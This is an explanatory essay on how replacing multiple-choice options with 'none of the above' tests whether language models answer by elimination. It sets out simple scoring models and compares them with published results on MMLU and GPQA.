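# "None of the above" as a test of option elimination in language models

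## How multiple-choice questions can be answered by elimination, and what "none of the above" changes

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, which is why schools use them and largely why they have become a standard way to test large language models, the AI systems that generate text in chatbots. A well-known weakness of the format is that someone who doesn't know the answer can sometimes find it by ruling out the other options, and then earns the same mark as someone who knew it.

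Exam writers have long used "none of the above", which bears on this weakness because it removes the guarantee that one of the other options is correct. Researchers now try it on language models. They take a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), replace one option in each question with "none of the above", and measure how far a model's accuracy falls. The model may have been relying on elimination, but it may also have memorised the original answers, be biased against the phrase, or be facing questions that no longer make sense. It is also unclear whether the altered questions still measure the same ability as the originals.

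### One item, answered three ways

An item is a multiple-choice question together with its options. The question text is the stem, the option the marker counts as correct is the key, and the other options are distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses q for the question, C for the set of choices, and a for the correct choice in C. The number of options is usually written k.

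Here is an item with k = 4, an example that Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, use when explaining which questions can take a "none of the above" option:

What is the chemical symbol for gold?

- A. Au
- B. Ag
- C. Fe
- D. Cu

The simplest way to get this right is to read the stem, recall the answer, "Au", and look for it in the list. The options are needed only to find which letter to write down. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from NBME, the organisation responsible for much of American medical testing, has a rule for writers based on this: a good test-taker should usually be able to cover the options and still arrive at the answer.

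Another way is to compare the options. Suppose the answerer has a faint sense that Au is the symbol for gold, a fainter sense that Ag is, and no sense that Fe or Cu is. The answerer picks Au because it looks better than the other options, without having concluded that it is correct. Some option will always look better than the others. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) takes its title from the hypothesis that language models answer multiple-choice questions (MCQA is multiple-choice question answering) this way.

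The answerer can also reject options. Someone who knows that Ag is silver, Fe is iron and Cu is copper can conclude that the answer must be Au, even if they have never seen that symbol. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) defines the process of elimination as a process in which the model aims to pick an incorrect choice and ideally repeats the step until one option remains. Rejection differs from comparison because it judges each option separately, so it can leave one option, several or none.

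Eliminating only some of the wrong options still helps. An answerer who can rule out only Fe and Cu, and then guesses, is right half the time instead of a quarter. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that distractors make this easier because a writer composes them to be plausible for one question alone, so eliminating a few of them can be enough.

People mix these methods. Psychologists have studied this using matrix puzzles, in which people find the missing piece of a grid of figures. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (von Gugelberg, 2026) describes "constructive matching", in which people build the missing piece in their heads and then search for it, and "response elimination", in which they shift back and forth between the grid and the candidate pieces. In a hybrid method, people work out one rule of the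 puzzle, discard the candidates that break it, and repeat. In the gold example, someone using the hybrid method would remember that the symbol starts with A, which leaves Au and Ag, and then that Ag is silver.

Ordinary marking gives all of these the same score, since they all end in "A". One remedy is to ask for the eliminations directly. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares scoring rules borrowed from education, includes a rule under which the answerer lists every option it believes is wrong. The score is the fraction of the wrong options that it lists, or zero if it also lists the correct one. Listing Fe and Cu would earn two thirds of a point. Using "none of the above" is a less direct method that keeps the usual marking and changes the options.

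### What researchers do to the item

In a keyed "none of the above" (NOTA) item, that phrase replaces the key and becomes the correct answer. The gold item now offers Ag, Fe, Cu and "none of the above". *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) argues that this removes every link of wording or concept between the stem and the correct option, so a model that has only memorized that "gold" and "Au" go together has nothing to match. The paper adds that the phrase is common in exams but seldom the right answer, so association alone would lead a model away from it.

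An answerer who compares options is likely to choose Ag here, because it still looks better than Fe and Cu. But someone who can reject all three symbols can choose "none of the above" without knowing that the correct symbol is Au. Questions where "none of the above" is the correct answer are therefore hard for answerers who compare options or can eliminate only some of them, but not for those who can eliminate them all. This means a high score doesn't prove that the model could have produced the answer.

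The wording varies. "None of the above" only makes sense as the last option, so Sánchez Salido and colleagues write "None of the other answers". Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, shuffle their options and write "No other option is correct".

A distractor NOTA item keeps the correct answer and replaces a wrong option with "none of the above". If the options are Au, Ag, Fe and "none of the above", for example, Au is still correct. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, replaced rupee with the phrase in a question about the currency of Korea whose other options were yen, won, peso and renminbi. Test-takers might learn to ignore the phrase if it were never correct, so Little added filler items that made it the right answer one time in five. Tam and colleagues at one point call the phrase an "additional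 distractor", but their procedure substitutes it for one of the three wrong options, chosen at random.

Mixed replacement combines the two designs in a single test. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) deletes one of the k options at random and appends "none of the above". With four options, this removes the key in about a quarter of the items. Raman and colleagues instead replace the key in exactly 1/k of the questions and a random distractor in the rest. The difference hardly matters in a large benchmark. Over 1,000 four-option items, random deletion would make "none of the above" the correct answer to 250 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.

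"None of the above" (NOTA) has to replace the correct option, because adding it to the end would leave the right answer on the list. The gold item would then read Au, Ag, Fe, Cu, "none of the above", and, as Elhady and colleagues note, an added NOTA can never be correct while the key stays. The extra option lowers the success rate of a blind guess from 25% to 20%, but it doesn't require anyone to notice that an answer is missing.

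A researcher can also delete the correct option without replacing it. The question about gold then offers only Ag, Fe and Cu, all of which are wrong. Ordinary accuracy would be zero for every model, so the researcher has to look for some other response, such as a statement that none of the options fits. The task also depends on whether the model has been warned that this can happen. Eltahir and colleagues distinguish questions that print "none of these" as an option from questions that don't print it but have instructions permitting the answer "none".

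The last alteration is to add an abstention option, such as "I don't know". "None of the above" is a true or false claim about the options, whereas "I don't know" is a statement about the answerer's knowledge. A chemist asked for the symbol for gold and shown only Ag, Fe and Cu should not answer "I don't know", because she knows that none of them is gold.

Under ordinary marking, test-takers have no reason to abstain, because a guess might be right and an abstention earns nothing. Researchers therefore often pair the option to abstain with a penalty for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* includes negative marking, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer, where k is the number of options. With four options, a blind guess has an expected score of 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0, the same as abstaining. After ruling out one wrong option, a test-taker who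 guesses has an expected score of 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to guess blindly but still rewards elimination.

Kim and Jung (2026) combine the last two designs in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They remove the correct option, let the model answer ABSTAIN, and state in advance that a correct answer scores +4, an invalid choice −1 and abstaining 0. If p is the probability the model assigns to its top option being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when 4p − (1 − p) is above zero, or p is above 0.2. With the correct option removed, the actual probability is zero, but the model has to work that out. Their main instructions also require the model to abstain when no listed option is valid, so ABSTAIN can mean either "none of the above" or "I don't know".

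### What a constant answer would score

A program that ignores the question and chooses "none of the above" wherever it appears would have an accuracy equal to the share of items where that option is correct. This makes it a useful check on each design.

| Alteration | Options for the gold item | Correct response | Accuracy of "always NOTA" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed NOTA | Ag, Fe, Cu, NOTA | NOTA | 100% |
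| Distractor NOTA | Au, Ag, Fe, NOTA | Au | 0% |
| Mixed replacement | NOTA in place of one random option | NOTA in a quarter of items | 25% |
| Extra NOTA | Au, Ag, Fe, Cu, NOTA | Au | 0% |
| Key removed, no NOTA | Ag, Fe, Cu | Reject the list | Cannot be chosen; any listed option scores 0% |
| Abstention option | Au, Ag, Fe, Cu, "I don't know" | Au | Cannot be chosen; "always I don't know" scores 0% |

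The 100% in the top row is a serious problem for any test made up only of keyed NOTA items, because a model that always picks NOTA would get a perfect score without reasoning, while one that always avoids it would score zero however much chemistry it knew. Distractor NOTA items reverse the bias. A model that never picks NOTA has only three options left, and Tam and colleagues point out that its blind guesses then succeed 33% of the time instead of 25%. Under mixed replacement with four options, "always NOTA" does no better than chance.

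A program that always picks the same letter would score about 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. It would score the same if "none of the above" replaced the correct option in each question and kept its position. But if the phrase always comes last, always picking D means always picking "none of the above", so a preference for the last position looks the same as a preference for the phrase.

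### When removing the key makes another option right

All of this assumes that the distractors are plainly false, as they are in the gold item, where Ag does not become the symbol for gold when Au is removed. Elhady and colleagues call this a single-correct-answer item. They contrast it with a single-best-answer item, in which several options are defensible and the key is only the best of them. Removing the key from a single-best-answer item makes the runner-up the right answer.

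Tam and colleagues give an example from biology. The question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed far enough to have the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the correct answer is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", an answerer might reasonably choose "an embryo", the stage just before a fetus, as the closest description available. The marker would count that as an error. One could reply that "an embryo" was wrong before the change and still is, so perhaps the question is only ambiguous. Either way, picking "an embryo" doesn't show that a model is unable to reject wrong options.

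Medical questions can be clearer cases, because many ask for the most likely diagnosis. The NBME guide gives an example about a 32-year-old man with weakness spreading through his limbs after a respiratory infection. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the guide describes the four other options as "not wholly wrong" and ranks them from least to most likely. Polymyositis, a muscle disease, comes second. If Guillain-Barré syndrome were removed, polymyositis would be the most likely diagnosis on the list, so "none of the above" would be the wrong answer to the question as worded.

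Researchers have tried to filter such items out. Tam and colleagues use "none of the above" only where the question has a definite, checkable answer and the options do not form a natural sequence. They would exclude a choice among needle sizes of 18, 20, 22 and 24 gauge, for example, because a neighbouring size would become the obvious substitute if the correct one were removed. Elhady and colleagues keep single-best-answer items in the test but leave them unaltered. This slightly lowers the score of a program that always answers "none of the above", because those items do not include that option. If a fifth of a four-option test stayed unaltered, the program would score 20% instead of 25%. The share of single-best-answer items varies by benchmark.

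### Two ways to state a drop, and a correction for guessing

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original items and 40% on the altered ones. The point drop is 40 percentage points, and the relative drop is 50%, because the model lost half of its original accuracy. Papers use both measures, and the choice can change which model looks worse. A fall from 90% to 60% and a fall from 45% to 15% are both 30 points, but the relative drops are 33% and 67%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues use "drop" to mean the relative drop.

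Neither figure allows for guessing. A score of 25% on four-option items may reflect no knowledge at all, so a common correction rescales accuracy to put chance at zero and a perfect score at one:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For 80% on four-option items this gives (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.73. For 40% it gives 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. The model that seemed to keep half of its performance is now much nearer to chance than to where it started. (The formula is negative marking in another guise: a test-taker who never abstains gets exactly this average score per item.)

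Sánchez Salido and colleagues do not calculate a relative drop from the corrected scores, because zero on this scale means chance performance rather than no correct answers, and scores can fall below it. For example, a model that fell from 80% to 10% would have a corrected score of −0.20 on the altered items and a "relative drop" of 127%.

The correction also assumes that a model with no knowledge guesses evenly among the options. On items where "none of the above" is the correct answer, a model that never chooses it gets a corrected score of −0.33 and a model that always chooses it gets a perfect 1, whether or not either model knows the symbol for gold.

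## What different ways of answering would score on altered questions

To interpret a fall in accuracy on altered questions, we need some idea of how large a fall to expect. That depends on how the model got the original questions right, and simple arithmetic gives the expected scores for several methods of answering. These methods are idealised, and a real language model probably mixes them.

### An answerer who can only eliminate

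An eliminator never works out the answer from the stem and can only recognise some of the wrong options as wrong. *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) describes test-takers who first eliminate the answers they recognise as wrong and then guess at random among the rest. The model is named after Leo Nedelsky, who in 1954 proposed a way of setting exam standards that assumes a borderline student answers like this. Some exams tell people to do it. The instructions described in *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (2025) are to skip an item if the answer would be a sheer guess among all the choices, but otherwise to guess.

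In the model of Bechger and colleagues, the chance of rejecting a distractor depends on the test-taker's ability and on how hard that distractor is to recognise as wrong. A simpler version is enough to show what NOTA does. It assumes that the eliminator:

- rejects each distractor with the same probability r, independently of the others;
- never rejects the key;
- guesses evenly among the options that survive;
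- chooses NOTA only after rejecting everything else.

To work out the scores, picture the eliminator going through the options in random order and taking the first one it can't reject. This gives every surviving option an equal chance, so it amounts to guessing evenly among them. On a four-option item the key is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth. If it comes first, the eliminator takes it. If it comes second, the eliminator has to reject one distractor to reach it, which happens with probability r. The third and fourth places require two and three rejections, with probabilities r² and r³. The average of the four cases is

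original score = (1 + r + r² + r³) / 4

On a keyed NOTA item the eliminator is right only if it rejects all three distractors:

keyed NOTA score = r³

On a distractor NOTA item the key is still there and the eliminator never rejects it, so it never gets as far as choosing NOTA. In effect it faces a three-option item:

distractor NOTA score = (1 + r + r²) / 3

An eliminator that recognises 70% of distractors scores 63% on the original items, 34% on items where "none of the above" is the correct answer, and 73% on items where it is a distractor. If it recognises 90% of distractors, the scores are 86%, 73% and 90%.

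At r = 0.7, replacing the key with NOTA lowers accuracy by 29 points, or 46% of the original accuracy, even though this answerer has memorised nothing. If it rejects only two of the three distractors, it has an even chance of answering an original item correctly but no chance when NOTA is the correct answer.

The score can even fall below chance, since r³ is under 25% whenever r is below about 0.63. An eliminator at that level still gets 57% on the originals. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that several models did worse than random guessing on keyed NOTA items, and they take this as a sign that the models "rely almost purely on memorization". The fact that patchy knowledge could also push a score below chance weakens that inference. But patchy knowledge couldn't explain all of their results. An eliminator that got 66% on the originals would still get about 38% on the keyed NOTA items,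 while GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 66% to 9%.

### Mixed replacement should leave the eliminator's score unchanged

A four-option mixed test is one quarter keyed NOTA items and three quarters distractor NOTA items, so the eliminator's expected score is

¼ × r³ + ¾ × (1 + r + r²) / 3 = (1 + r + r² + r³) / 4

which is exactly its score on the original items. At r = 0.7, a quarter of the items at 34% and three quarters at 73% average out to 63% again. The same is true for any number of options.

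The random reading order explains why. Suppose the researcher replaces the option that the eliminator reads last. The eliminator reaches that option only after rejecting all the others, and then picks it whether it is "Au" or "none of the above".

One might object that the eliminator is too reluctant to choose NOTA, because a surviving option could easily be a distractor that it failed to recognise. On a mixed test this reluctance is correct. Take 1,000 items with r = 0.7, and look at those where exactly one listed option survives. There will be about 368 of these among the 750 items that still have their key, and about 110 among the 250 that don't. The surviving option is therefore right 77% of the time. (In general, each surviving option is more likely to be right than NOTA by a factor of 1/(1 − r).)

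Elhady and colleagues designed their mixed test on the hypothesis that noticing a missing answer is harder than picking out one that is present. The eliminator does lose points when the correct answer is missing, but it gains back exactly as many on the items where a distractor was removed. Partial knowledge of this kind therefore can't fully explain why the models they tested lost 12.1 points on average. The models may have chosen NOTA too rarely or too often, or something else about the new format may have lowered their scores.

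### Answerers who solve, compare or guess

A solver works out an answer from the stem, looks for it in the list, and chooses NOTA if it isn't there. Removing the key doesn't lower the score of a solver that works out the right answer. It can raise the score of one that makes a mistake, because a wrong answer that matches none of the options leads to NOTA, which is now the correct choice.

Suppose a solver reaches the right answer on 60% of items, a wrong answer that is on the list on 28%, and a wrong answer that isn't on the list on 12%. On the original items, it guesses in this last case and is right a quarter of the time, so it scores 63%. It scores 72% on keyed NOTA items and 60% on distractor NOTA items. Tam and colleagues describe mathematics questions in roughly this way, with calculation first and the options afterwards, and they found some of their smallest drops on those questions.

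Eltahir and colleagues separate solving from elimination without using NOTA. They pool the options from several questions about the same text and ask the model to assign an answer to each question. A model that recognises the right answer should lose no accuracy. A model that was picking the least implausible of four options should do worse, because it has many more plausible options to rule out. They call this loss the "elimination credit". On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, it was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 for the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. Weaker models apparently depend more on elimination, in which case the same alteration would test different things in different models.

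A comparer picks the best-looking listed option and never chooses NOTA. This is close to the hypothesis of *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. A comparer scores 0% on keyed NOTA items but gains a little on distractor NOTA items, because the replacement sometimes removes a distractor that it preferred to the key. If it ranks the key first on 63% of items and second on 20%, then a third of that 20% become correct, and its score on distractor NOTA items is 70%. On a mixed test it gets three quarters of 70%, or about 52%. That is 11 points below its original score, close to the average drop that Elhady and colleagues measured.

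This calculation assumes that removing one option doesn't change how the comparer ranks the others. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gives some support for this from lists with several correct options. When the correct option with the highest probability is removed, scaling up the remaining probabilities to add up to one predicts the probability of the next correct option with an average error of 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and dataset.

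Finally, a guesser makes the same eliminations as the eliminator but treats NOTA as one more live option, which it can never reject. On a keyed NOTA item the phrase simply takes over the role of the key, so at r = 0.7 the guesser still scores 63%. On a distractor NOTA item the key has to compete with NOTA even when both of the remaining distractors are gone:

distractor NOTA score = r²/2 + 2r(1 − r)/3 + (1 − r)²/4

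The three terms cover the cases where the guesser eliminates both distractors, one, or neither. At r = 0.7 they sum to 41%. Even a guesser who recognised every distractor would score only 50%.

All of these answerers score 63% on the original items:

| Answerer | Original | Keyed NOTA | Distractor NOTA | Mixed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminator, r = 0.7 | 63% | 34% | 73% | 63% |
| Solver, right on 60% of items | 63% | 72% | 60% | 63% |
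| Comparer, key ranked first on 63% and second on 20% | 63% | 0% | 70% | 52% |
| Guesser, r = 0.7 | 63% | 63% | 41% | 46% |

Whether distractor NOTA items are easier or harder than the originals depends largely on whether an unsure answerer will guess NOTA. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, predicts that both kinds of NOTA item are harder than the originals, although guessing partly offsets this when NOTA is correct. Contrary to this prediction, the eliminator scores higher on distractor NOTA items than on the originals, because it never guesses NOTA and so has one fewer distractor to choose from.

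### Why the two scores belong together

A keyed NOTA score that doesn't drop could come from a solver or from a guesser who knows much less. The distractor NOTA score distinguishes them, since the solver gets 60% in the table and the guesser 41%. Similarly, a high distractor NOTA score is weak evidence that a model can reject a full list of wrong options, because the comparer gets 70% and can't do it at all.

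An experiment by Tam and colleagues shows how one score alone can mislead. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on pairs of right and wrong responses, including responses to NOTA items, and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary questions. The version trained on NOTA items had a higher keyed NOTA score (57.7% against 28.5%) but a lower distractor NOTA score (54.7% against 64.1%), and the two versions were almost equally accurate on ordinary questions. Someone who saw only the keyed score could conclude that the model had learned to reject wrong answers.

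Tam and colleagues average the two NOTA scores with equal weight, and the result rises from 46% to 56%. With the three-to-one weights of a four-option mixed test, both versions of the model score about 55%. Much of the apparent improvement could come from a greater tendency to choose NOTA.

### Where the eliminator is unrealistic

The assumption that rejections are independent is doubtful. Someone who knows that Ag is silver probably also knows that Fe is iron, so rejections will tend to cluster in items on familiar topics. In the extreme case, an answerer rejects all three distractors on some items and none on the others. To score 63% on the originals, it would have to reject all three on 51% of items, so it would score 51% on the keyed NOTA items, well above the 34% expected under independence. At the other extreme, an answerer always rejects at least two distractors but rejects all three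 on only 27% of items. It would also score 63% on the originals, but only 27% on the keyed NOTA items.

So elimination alone could lower an original score of 63% by anywhere from 12 to 37 points. The highest possible score on the altered questions, 51%, is the original score corrected for guessing. The result for mixed replacement holds more generally, because the argument from reading order works for any pattern of rejections, provided that removing one option doesn't affect how the answerer judges the others.

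Real answerers also sometimes reject the key. Frary (1980) showed in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* that misinformation always gives a lower expected score than complete ignorance. Someone who is sure only that Au is not gold will score 0% on the original item, where a blind guess would average 25%. On the keyed NOTA version, this mistake does not lower the expected score, because Au is no longer an option.

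If the eliminator with r = 0.7 also rejects the key 10% of the time, its original score falls from 63% to 58% and its distractor NOTA score from 73% to 66%, while its keyed NOTA score stays at 34%. The drop from replacing the key therefore shrinks to 24 points. Mixed replacement still leaves the score at 58%, as long as the eliminator guesses evenly on original items where it has rejected every option.

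Language models do make this kind of mistake. When Eltahir and colleagues offered "none of these" as an option, their eleven text models chose it on between 9% and 27% of the questions whose answer was still in the list, which the eliminator would never do. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), models that take both images and text had to reject three options, and the fourth counted as their answer. On one version of a visual recognition test, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64.9% to 52.8%, so it rejected the key on about 47% of the items. This overstates how often it would reject the key by choice, because it had to reject three options even if it recognised only one as wrong.

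The elimination prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* avoids that problem by letting the model eliminate any number of options. The model's answers would give direct estimates of r and of how often it rejects the key. They would also be more informative than ordinary answers, since Bechger and colleagues show that knowing which options a test-taker rejected reveals more about ability than knowing which one they chose.

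Single-best-answer items cause a different kind of error, in the marking. When NOTA replaces the key in one of these items, someone who knew everything would choose the next-best option and be marked wrong. If a fifth of the items were of this type, that person would score 80% on a test made up entirely of keyed NOTA items and lose 5 points on a four-option mixed test. Elhady and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the items in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, are of this type. Their automatic classifier excluded nearly 99% of such items from alteration, so these items can account for very little of the 12-point drop in their study.

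## Replacement experiments on general-knowledge benchmarks

Most of the large replacement experiments use MMLU, whose 14,042 four-option questions range from school mathematics to professional law. Accuracy fell in all of them, usually by more than would be expected from elimination alone. The models tested mostly date from 2022 to early 2025, and the few results on newer models look different.

### An early test at Anthropic

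In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied calibration, or whether the answers that a model considers 70% likely are right 70% of the time. They tested a series of Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But a model can achieve this by comparing a few concrete options. To see whether the models could judge each option independently, the researchers replaced the last option in every question with "none of the above".

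In one of their examples, the question is who was the first president of the United States, and the options are Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. The altered version replaces Michael Jackson with "none of the above", so Washington is still correct. On MMLU the phrase always replaced option D, so it was correct only when D had been the key. This is a version of mixed replacement in which the replaced letter stays the same. Tam and colleagues later mistakenly described it as replacing the key in every question. An eliminator's score should have stayed about the same if the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

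Accuracy fell substantially (the paper shows this in charts, without exact figures). Calibration for option D also became much worse, and the largest model was strongly biased against choosing it. A lack of examples in which "none of the above" was correct doesn't explain these results. The prompt contained five solved questions, and the chance that at least one of them had D as its answer is about 76%. With 20 solved questions, such an example is almost certain to appear, but using 20 didn't help.

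Kadavath and colleagues then showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions, except that it was overconfident at the extremes. It therefore had useful information about single options, but apparently didn't use it properly when the correct answer was "none of the above". Good calibration doesn't guarantee high accuracy, however, and a question whose correct answer is "none of the above" requires the model to reject all three other options. A model that gets each rejection right 90% of the time, independently, will reject all three only 73% of the time.

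### Twenty-eight models, with the phrase as key and as distractor

Tam and colleagues ran the broadest experiment. They screened MMLU for questions suited to a "none of the above" option and gave 28 models three versions of each. The phrase always appeared in the same position as the option it replaced, so a preference for a particular letter could not be mistaken for a preference for or against the phrase. The models wrote a chain of thought before answering.

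The models scored an average of 73.8% on the original items, 35.0% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, and 67.4% when it was a wrong option. Every model did worse on both altered versions than on the originals.

| Model | Original | Keyed NOTA | Distractor NOTA | Lowest keyed score for an eliminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 66% | 85% | 82% |
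| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 49% | 83% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80% | 21% | 76% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 39% | 75% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% | 61% | 39% |
| Average of all 28 | 74% | 35% | 67% | 48% |

Tam and colleagues report a consistent 30–50% drop in accuracy when "None of the above" is the correct answer. In percentage points, 20 of the 28 models fall within that range, but the drops across all models range from 16 to 60 points. The relative drops range from 28% for DeepSeek-V3 to 79% for Yi-1.5-6B, a small Chinese model.

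The smallest drops in percentage points came from models that already had low scores. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 27% to 8%. It scored 17% on the distractor items, which is worse than guessing, although other researchers have measured it at about 59% on MMLU. The models had to finish with a line naming a letter and had a limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so some of these errors may be responses that gave no answer.

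Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B have identical scores on the original questions and almost identical scores on the distractor items, but their scores on the keyed items differ by 18 points. A difference in the kind of knowledge that the original questions measure doesn't explain this gap.

### Elimination predicts higher scores than these

The elimination model from the previous section has one free parameter, r, the probability of recognising a distractor as wrong. Setting r to 0.8 gives 73.8% accuracy on the original items, which matches the observed average. The elimination model then predicts 51.2% on keyed NOTA items and 81.3% on distractor NOTA items. The observed averages were 16 points lower on the keyed items and 14 points lower on the distractor items.

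This fit is rough because it sets one parameter to match one number, averages over models of very different ability, and makes the doubtful assumption that rejections are independent. But dropping that assumption leads to much the same conclusion. As the previous section showed, an eliminator's keyed score is lowest if it always rejects at least two distractors. To score 73.8% on the originals, such an eliminator must reject all three on 47.6% of items, so elimination allows no keyed score below 47.6%, however the knowledge is distributed. The distractor score would have to be between 77% and 83%.

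Both actual averages fall below these ranges. Of the 24 models that scored above 50% on the original items, only Qwen2.5-1.5B reached its minimum on the keyed items.

A simple dislike of the phrase can't account for this, because it would lower the keyed score but raise the distractor score or leave it unchanged. A liking for the phrase would do the opposite. Assuming that the eliminator sometimes rejects the key doesn't help either. That would lower the distractor score, but the eliminator would then need to recognise more distractors to reach 73.8% on the originals, which would raise its predicted keyed score.

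Faulty questions could be part of the explanation, since some of the screened questions may still have a defensible second-best option. But about a quarter of the questions would have to be faulty to bring 47.6% down to 35%, and faulty questions would not explain the results on the distractor items, where the correct answer is still available.

More likely, the models behaved differently on different questions, ignoring the phrase on some and choosing it too readily on others. Suppose a model acts like the comparer on half of the items, picking whichever listed option looks best, and like the guesser on the other half, treating the phrase as one more option it can't rule out. With suitable numbers, it would score about 37% on the keyed items and 62% on the distractor items, not far from the averages. Other mixtures would fit the averages about as well, so the two scores aren't enough to determine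 which mixture is right.

A test-taker who works out the right answer and sees that it is missing will choose "none of the above", and so will one who rejects every distractor. The keyed score therefore implies that the average model did one or the other on at most 35% of the items. It doesn't limit what the models could have done, because they may have had knowledge they didn't use.

In an example from Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked which of four molecules are steroids, but the correct combination, testosterone and progesterone, had been removed from the options. The model chose a combination that added DNA to these two, although it correctly answered, when asked separately, that DNA is not a steroid. One example doesn't show how common such cases are.

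They also had the models sort customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories or "other". The 500 items that belonged in "other" were lines of unrelated conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash put 96% of these in "other" and GPT-4o-mini 85%, compared with scores of 59% and 49% on keyed NOTA items. These two models can therefore reject a long list of options when the input is unrelated to it. Rejecting every option is harder on MMLU because its distractors were written to be tempting. Gemma 2 27B did better on the keyed items, scoring 45% on them and 6% on "other", so performance on one task is a poor predictor of performance on the other.

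### Wording and subject

If keyed NOTA items measured only the ability to reject wrong options, it shouldn't matter how the correct option expresses that they are all wrong. Tam and colleagues tried four versions on three models:

| Wording of the correct option | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13% | 22% | 38% | 24% |
| "No valid options" | 22% | 34% | 41% | 32% |
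| "None of the options given is correct" | 26% | 36% | 49% | 37% |
| "None of the above" | 32% | 32% | 48% | 37% |

Llama's score more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the distractors are the same. "Answer not found" reads more like an error message than an answer, but even the two most natural wordings, which have equal averages, differ by 6 points for Llama, in the opposite direction from the other two models. A gap of a few points between two models on keyed items could therefore come from the choice of phrase.

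The drop also varied by subject. It was 14.6% in college mathematics, the smallest of any subject, and 20.1% in high school mathematics, compared with 46.8% in marketing and 48.1% in business ethics. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the average over all subjects is 34, far below the relative drop of 53%. Tam and colleagues attribute the small drops in mathematics to models calculating an answer before looking at the options, whereas in business ethics a model has to compare the merits of the options.

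Measurements of confidence, taken as the probability GPT-4o-mini gave to the option it chose, fit this explanation. Confidence fell by 0.03 on average when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, but it rose by 0.048 on the college mathematics questions that the model got right. One would expect this rise if the model solved those questions, because a calculated answer that isn't on the list is good evidence for "none of the above".

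The explanation doesn't fit some of the other subjects well. The drop in elementary mathematics was 31.1%, twice that in college mathematics, even though simple arithmetic should be the easiest to calculate without looking at the options. Global facts, where questions usually require recall rather than calculation, had the second-smallest drop at 15.0%. Part of the pattern may come from measuring drops in percentage points, since models that start with low scores on a subject can't lose many. Business ethics and marketing also seem likely to contain more questions with several defensible answers, where choosing the second-best answer may be reasonable.

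### Retraining raised one score and lowered the other

Tam and colleagues then tried to correct the weakness through training. They took 4,650 questions from MMLU's training set, made keyed and distractor versions of each, and had Llama 3 8B write eight answers to every version. They trained one copy of the model to imitate correct answers (supervised training) and another to favour the correct answer in pairs of correct and incorrect ones (preference training). For comparison, they trained a third copy on ordinary questions only. They tested all three on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions not used in training.

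| Training | MMLU original | MMLU keyed | MMLU distractor | GPQA original | GPQA keyed | GPQA distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% | 31.3% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| Supervised, with NOTA | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% | 32.3% | 24.2% | 34.9% |
| Preference, with NOTA | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% | 29.8% | 38.9% | 30.0% |

As the previous section noted, the gain from preference training disappears on MMLU if the two NOTA scores are weighted as they would be in a mixed test. On GPQA the same weighting gives 34% for the ordinary model and 32% for each of the other models, so the training slightly lowered the score.

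Looking at which answers changed can help show whether the model learned to reject wrong options or just to choose "none of the above" more often. Before training, the model got 71.5% of keyed MMLU items wrong by choosing one of the listed options. Preference training changed 41% of these wrong answers to "none of the above". If the model had simply begun to choose the phrase more often, regardless of the question, it should also have abandoned about 41% of its correct answers on the distractor items, but the net loss was only 15%.

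The change was therefore selective on MMLU but hardly selective on GPQA, where training corrected 25% of the model's wrong answers on keyed items but also turned 23% of its right answers on distractor items into wrong ones.

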